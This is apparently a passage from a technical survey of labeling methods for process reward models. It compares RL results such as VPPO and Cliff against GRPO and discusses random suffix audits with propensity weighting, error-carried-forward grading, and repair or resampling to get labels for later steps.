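Liu and colleagues tested VPPO on three solvers and eight math benchmarks, averaging over 16 solutions per problem. They also tested a version of GRPO that, like VPPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. This version is the better baseline because it separates the effect of rewarding the prefix from the effect of removing the division.

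| Solver | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO gains between 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points on average over this baseline, although other methods score higher on some benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, prefix reward sizes (α) from 0.3 to 0.7 gave nearly the same average, but 0.9 gave 33.0%, which is worse than GRPO.

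Solvers trained with VPPO also solved more AIME problems when given 128 attempts at each. The share solved rose from 49.9% to 53.4% for the first solver in the table, from 53.3% to 59.9% for the second and from 68.1% to 70.6% for the third. This fits the idea that GRPO discourages promising approaches that happened to fail.

Another baseline, RTS, uses the location of the first error but gives the same advantage to every token of a wrong solution. It scored below GRPO on the two base models, but the comparison may be unfair to RTS. With the formula and settings that Liu and colleagues published, the reward for a wrong solution never exceeds 0.00005, so the label has almost no effect unless the whole group is wrong. The result may therefore be only weak evidence that the split matters more than the label.

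Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test. In their control, the same teacher model judges whether each solution is correct, but training gives every token in a solution the same advantage. The difference between this control and Cliff therefore shows roughly what the location of the error adds. They used two solvers, three teachers and two subjects, which makes 12 settings. The table gives averages over the three teachers:

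| Solver and subject | GRPO | GRPO with the teacher's verdict | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math | 61.7% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, math | 49.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 24.2% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, coding | 21.7% | 23.2% | 23.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement in math comes from the location of the error, while more than half of the improvement in coding comes from the teacher's verdict on the whole solution. In one coding setting, the control scored 24.94% and Cliff 24.93%, although Han and colleagues write that Cliff was best in every setting.

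These results also depend on Cliff using the teacher's labels only on problems the teacher solved correctly and falling back on GRPO for the rest. When Han and colleagues removed this restriction in math, scores fell by less than a point with the strongest teacher and by between 1.4 and 2.6 points with the two weaker ones. With Phi-4-mini as the solver, training with either weaker teacher then gave worse results than plain GRPO.

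## Ways to get labels for later steps

A team that wants labels for later steps can start the grader at a later step, have the grader continue after some flags, or fix the mistake and grade a new continuation. The team also has to decide how to judge a step that builds on an earlier mistake, and each of these choices changes what the labels measure.

### Changing the order of examination

A search engine can get more feedback on doubtful pages by listing them first. *Cascading Bandits* tested this in simulations with 16 pages, where good pages attracted 20% of users and poor ones 5%. The algorithms still chose the pages with the highest upper confidence bounds, but put the one with the lowest bound at the top. For lists of eight pages, CascadeUCB1's regret over 100,000 rounds fell from 574.8 to 181.4 clicks.

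The paper does not give a reason, but a rough calculation suggests one. Suppose a list holds seven good pages and one poor one. Order does not affect the chance of a click, so including the poor page reduces clicks by 0.8⁷ × 0.15 = 0.031 per round in any position. Every user examines the poor page if it is at the top, but only 21% (0.8⁷) do if it is at the bottom. Putting it at the top therefore lets the learner reject it in about a fifth as many rounds, with about a fifth as many lost clicks.

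| List length | Users who reach a poor page in last place | Largest saving by this calculation | Regret, best page first | Regret, worst page first | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.25 times | 1,290 | 1,160 | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 51% | 2.0 times | 987 | 660 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 21% | 4.8 times | 575 | 181 | 3.2 times |

The actual savings are smaller, probably because early lists contain several poor pages and the doubtful one is not always last. The published regret bound does not reflect the effect because its proof assigns a loss of 0.15 whenever a user examines a poor page. When the poor page is at the top of the list, the true loss is 0.031, since the user may still click one of the seven pages below.

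A solver can rarely reorder its steps, but a grader can start judging at a later one. In the 20-step example with a flaw chance of 0.1 per step, a grader who starts at step 11 reaches step 20 in 38.7% of solutions (0.9⁹), compared with 13.5% for one who starts at step 1. This assumes that steps keep their usual flaw rate after an error. The grader judges step 11 in every solution, so the labels identify its flaw rate across all solutions, including those with earlier errors. For each later step, the labels give the flaw rate when every step from step 11 up to that point is sound.

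Labels from graders who start at step 11 cannot show whether the whole solution is sound. A team can check whole solutions and still get labels for later steps by starting half the graders at step 1 and half at step 11, which gives step 20 a verdict in 26% of solutions. Starting at step 11 saves less effort than the number of judged steps suggests, because a grader usually has to read the first ten steps to understand the eleventh.

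### Auditing suffixes at random

Alternatively, the grader can start at the top as usual and sometimes continue past the first flaw. After the first flag in a solution, a computer prompts the grader, with probability λ, to judge the remaining steps too.

In the 20-step example, an average of 11.2 steps come after the first flaw. Auditing 10% of suffixes therefore adds 1.1 judged steps per solution to the usual 8.8. Step 20 then gets a verdict in 22% of solutions (0.135 + 0.1 × 0.865), up from 13.5%. For 100-step solutions, the chance of a verdict on the last step rises from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 10.

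Audits also end the permanent loss in the two-plan example, where an agent's deletion step had value by itself but the grader never reached it. With a 10% audit rate, 2,000 rounds of plan B would give the learner the 200 verdicts it needs. The learner would lose about 200 sound deletions and could then choose the better plan.

According to *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), practitioners in ranking typically run a randomization experiment to measure how often users see each position before correcting click data. An auditor has an easier task because the auditor sets the probability that each step is seen.

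### Weighting the audited verdicts

Audited steps stand in for the unaudited ones, so they need more weight. Let Y = 1 if step k is flawed and 0 otherwise, and let J = 1 if the grader judges it. The probability of a verdict, π, is 1 after a clean prefix and λ after an earlier flaw. The estimated flaw rate of step k over N solutions is

(1/N) × the sum of J × Y/π.

For any given solution, the average of J over the random audit decision is π, so the average of J × Y/π is Y. The estimate is therefore correct on average, no matter how strongly the steps depend on one another. With λ = 0.1, each flaw found in an audit counts ten times.

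Those large weights make the estimate noisier. Let θ be the overall flaw rate of step k, S the chance that the earlier steps are all sound, and q the flaw rate after an earlier flaw. The variance per solution is

θ(1 − θ) + ((1 − λ)/λ) × (1 − S) × q.

The first term would remain even if the grader judged every step. For step 10 with θ = q = 0.1, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.55. With 10,000 solutions, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if the grader judged every step. Without audits, the labels only narrow the flaw rate at step 10 to between 3.9% and 65%.

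Grading fewer solutions in full can estimate a late flaw rate more efficiently than audits. With the same total number of judged steps, a grader could judge about 5,000 solutions in full and get a standard error of 0.4 points for step 10. Audits make more sense when the team wants first-error labels on all 10,000 solutions anyway.

How often the grader makes the random decision also matters. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov, 2020) derives the chance that a search user examines a page, given the clicks above it. In the dependent click model, users always read on after a page they don't click, so this chance is the product of the chances of reading on after each earlier click. The same formula applies to a grader who decides again after every flag. With a 10% chance of continuing each time, a step after two flags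 gets a verdict with probability 0.01 and needs a weight of 100. After three flags, the weight is 1,000. If the grader instead decides once, at the first flag, whether to grade all the remaining steps, the weight stays at 10.

Vardasbi and colleagues cap their weights at 100 to limit variance. That cap would undercount flaws that come after three flags. In their simulations, when they used the true chances of reading on, their correction beat one based on the position-based model on every set of dependent-click data. With estimated chances, it did worse in one setting.

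### Using predictions to reduce the noise

A PRM's guesses about unaudited steps can reduce the variance without biasing the result. The idea comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2022) starts from a predicted reward and applies the weights only to the difference between the observed reward and the prediction.

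For audits, let m be the PRM's predicted chance that a step after an earlier flaw is itself flawed. The estimate uses m for every such step and adds (Y − m)/λ for each one the grader audits. The added term equals Y − m on average, so the estimate is correct on average even if the PRM is poor, provided the PRM was not trained on the same audits. In the variance formula, the PRM's mean squared error on these steps replaces q.

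If that error is 0.03, the standard error at step 10 falls from 0.8 to 0.5 points. The gain can be much larger if every step after an error counts as flawed. The weighted estimate without predictions then has a standard error of 2.4 points, because the number of audits varies by chance. A PRM that always predicts a flaw after an error reduces this to 0.5, the same as if the grader judged everything. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that their method reduces variance if each prediction lies between zero and twice the true value. A constant m must meet the same condition here.

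The method can also estimate how well a different solver would do. It weights the verdict on step k by the new solver's probability of writing the first k steps divided by the old solver's. If the new solver is 1.2 times as likely to write each step of a logged solution, the weight is 2.5 at step 5 and 38 at step 20. An audited verdict at step 20 would need ten times that weight, about 380.

This approach requires the old solver to have some chance of writing anything the new one might write, and the reward at every position to be known. First-error labels meet the second condition if the solver earns points only for its clean prefix, because every later step then earns zero, but not if sound steps in the suffix also earn points. Evidence for the method on long lists is also limited, since the simulations used lists of three to seven items. When rewards followed the cascade assumption, the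 method's advantage shrank as the lists grew, which Kiyohara and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting accurately for longer lists.

Duan and colleagues select solutions by the PRM's uncertainty, which works well for training. With half the annotation, their PRM matched one trained on all 100,000 labeled solutions. But flaw rates estimated from this sample would be biased, because the labeler never sees solutions on which the PRM is confident. An auditor can avoid this bias and still audit doubtful suffixes more often if every suffix has a known, positive chance of being audited. Suppose the PRM's typical error is 0.1 on half the suffixes and 0.4 on the rest. Auditing these at rates of 4% and 16%, respectively, instead of 10% throughout, reduces the audits' contribution to the variance by about 29%.

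Weighting cannot correct for a grader who reads the later steps carelessly during an audit, although planted errors could help detect this. A 10% audit also misses 90% of harmful actions, so it can measure how often an agent deletes the wrong folder but will rarely catch a particular deletion.

### Judging later steps with the error granted

A grader who reads past the first flawed step needs a rule for later steps that inherit the mistake. Under *error-carried-forward grading*, which is used in school exams, the grader takes the earlier wrong result as given and checks whether each later step follows from it.

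A physics example in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows what this rule can add. At step 2, a solution takes a body's starting height as 2R when the problem gives R, then uses 2R consistently. At step 7, it makes a separate mistake about relative displacement, and that mistake determines the final answer. The paper's annotators label only the earliest error, step 2. A grader who took the wrong height as given would pass the steps that merely use it and flag step 7.

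Researchers disagree about whether to grade a later step as if the earlier steps were correct. *SoK* (2026), a study of grading legal exams, proposes judging follow-on errors against the candidate's own earlier decision. In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) forbid this because a competition gives full points only if the entire solution is correct. If a solution computes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, their instructions require annotators to mark the second step incorrect, even though the addition is right.

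*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, takes an intermediate position. It labels a step after an error as correct if the step only restates or organizes what came before, and as incorrect if it uses the error to advance the argument. Two other schemes separate inherited mistakes from new ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has an "accumulation error" category for mistakes that spread from earlier steps. The model that labels solutions for *STEPS* (2026), a training method, marks up to three root-cause errors and leaves their consequences unmarked.

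| Scheme | A later step that correctly uses a wrong result | A new, separate mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *SoK* (proposal) | sound | flawed |
| Pandit and colleagues | flawed | flawed |
| *AudioProcessBench* | flawed if it advances the argument, with the original error's type | flawed, with its own type |
| *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* | accumulation error | a different error type |
| *STEPS* | unmarked | marked, within the limit of three |

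Labels that treat both columns alike cannot show how often a solver makes a new mistake after an earlier one. The labeling prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* suggests a remedy. It asks for one verdict on whether a step is mathematically valid on its own and another on whether it is consistent with earlier steps and the known facts. Step 4 of the rectangle solution would pass the first test and fail the second.

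Grading every step carefully takes a lot of expert time. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field. The annotators worked from official solutions, and each set of labels went through three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, or about 16 minutes per step. The annotators found 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect, counting both new and inherited errors.

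Asking a model judge for a verdict on every step can also improve the first-error label. Pandit and colleagues either prompted judges for the first error directly or prompted them for a verdict on each step and derived the first error from those verdicts. They scored the results by the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Prompting for every verdict raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, perhaps because the models examined each step more closely. But it lowered the score of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6.

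Granting an error is risky when the error changes the problem. In a case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified the mistake but gave carried-forward credit for later work on the wrong function, awarding 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 4 out of 5 and the human marker gave 1. In both cases, the later steps may well have followed from the mistake, but the experts were judging how much the work was worth rather than whether the steps followed.

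In some solutions, an error makes the rest of the argument worthless. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies a valid theorem to a wrongly constructed graph. Model judges that scored each part of the proof separately still gave credit for the theorem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader sometimes made the opposite mistake, treating long stretches of a proof as unproven because of a slip as small as a mislabeled point.

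The rule also needs to specify what the granted error replaces. The rectangle solution has the line 6w = 30, followed by w = 6. A grader who accepts both lines must also accept that 36 = 30, from which any conclusion follows. The grader therefore has to use w = 6 in place of 6w = 30.

### Repairing the flaw and grading what follows

Someone can correct the first flawed step and have the solver continue from there. The grader then judges the continuation up to its first flaw, and the process can repeat until the solution ends. Labelers could do something similar in the first phase of PRM800K.

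In the 20-step example, this takes an average of 1.9 repairs per solution and gives every step a verdict. With at most one repair, step 20 gets a verdict in 42% of solutions. These figures assume that a repair doesn't change the solver's error rate.

Repairs are most useful for late steps in hard problems. In the earlier example with a 20% flaw chance per step, getting 1,000 verdicts on step 20 required about 69,000 solutions. With repairs, it requires 1,000 solutions and about 3,800 repaired steps.

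With resampling, no one has to write corrections. The solver retries from the clean prefix, and the grader judges the new attempt. If the solver gets a step right 80% of the time, it needs 1.25 attempts on average, but if it succeeds only 1% of the time, it needs 100. With a fixed number of attempts, the surviving solutions again come mostly from easier problems.

Both methods label steps that differ from those in the original suffix. After a repair, step 4 of the rectangle solution becomes "2 × 5 = 10", and a verdict on that line doesn't show whether the solver would have noticed its wrong width.

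This difference can change which plan a learner should choose. In the version of the file-deletion example where plan B's deletion works better after a flawed list than after a sound one, repairing the list first would give an estimate of 80% for plan B, so the learner would prefer plan A, at 90%. Random audits would correctly estimate plan B's rate in actual use as 93.5%, so the learner would prefer plan B. But 80% would be the right figure if the company planned to have a person correct every list before the agent deleted anything.

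A repair also has to remove the whole error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a mistake often spans neighboring steps, so its exact position is debatable. In a probability problem from the paper, the annotator marked step 2, but the misconception was already in step 1. Correcting only step 2 would leave the prefix flawed, and the labels on later steps would be treated as if those steps followed a correct prefix.

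Monte Carlo labeling also resamples, but it does label the steps in the original suffix, though only by whether the solver can still reach the right answer from each one. It also takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues sampled eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly 80 GPU-seconds per step.

### Choosing a method for each objective

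| Objective | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often whole solutions are sound | Ordinary first-error labels | The grader detects flaws reliably |
| Find the best items when order does not affect the reward | Put doubtful items first | The items can change places |
| Estimate the overall flaw rate at one late step | Start some graders at that step | The grader has a rule for inherited errors |
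| Measure all the flaws or damage in solutions as written | Random audits with weights | Every suffix has a known, positive chance of an audit |
| Estimate how often a solver makes new mistakes after an error | Random audits with the error granted | Later steps still make sense once the error is granted |
| Estimate late-step performance when someone corrects earlier mistakes | Repair | The repair removes the whole error |
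| Get more late-step training labels without human corrections | Resampling from the clean prefix | The solver can sometimes get past the failed step |
| Catch rare, irreversible actions | Judge every such action, even after a flag | The team can recognize these actions in advance |
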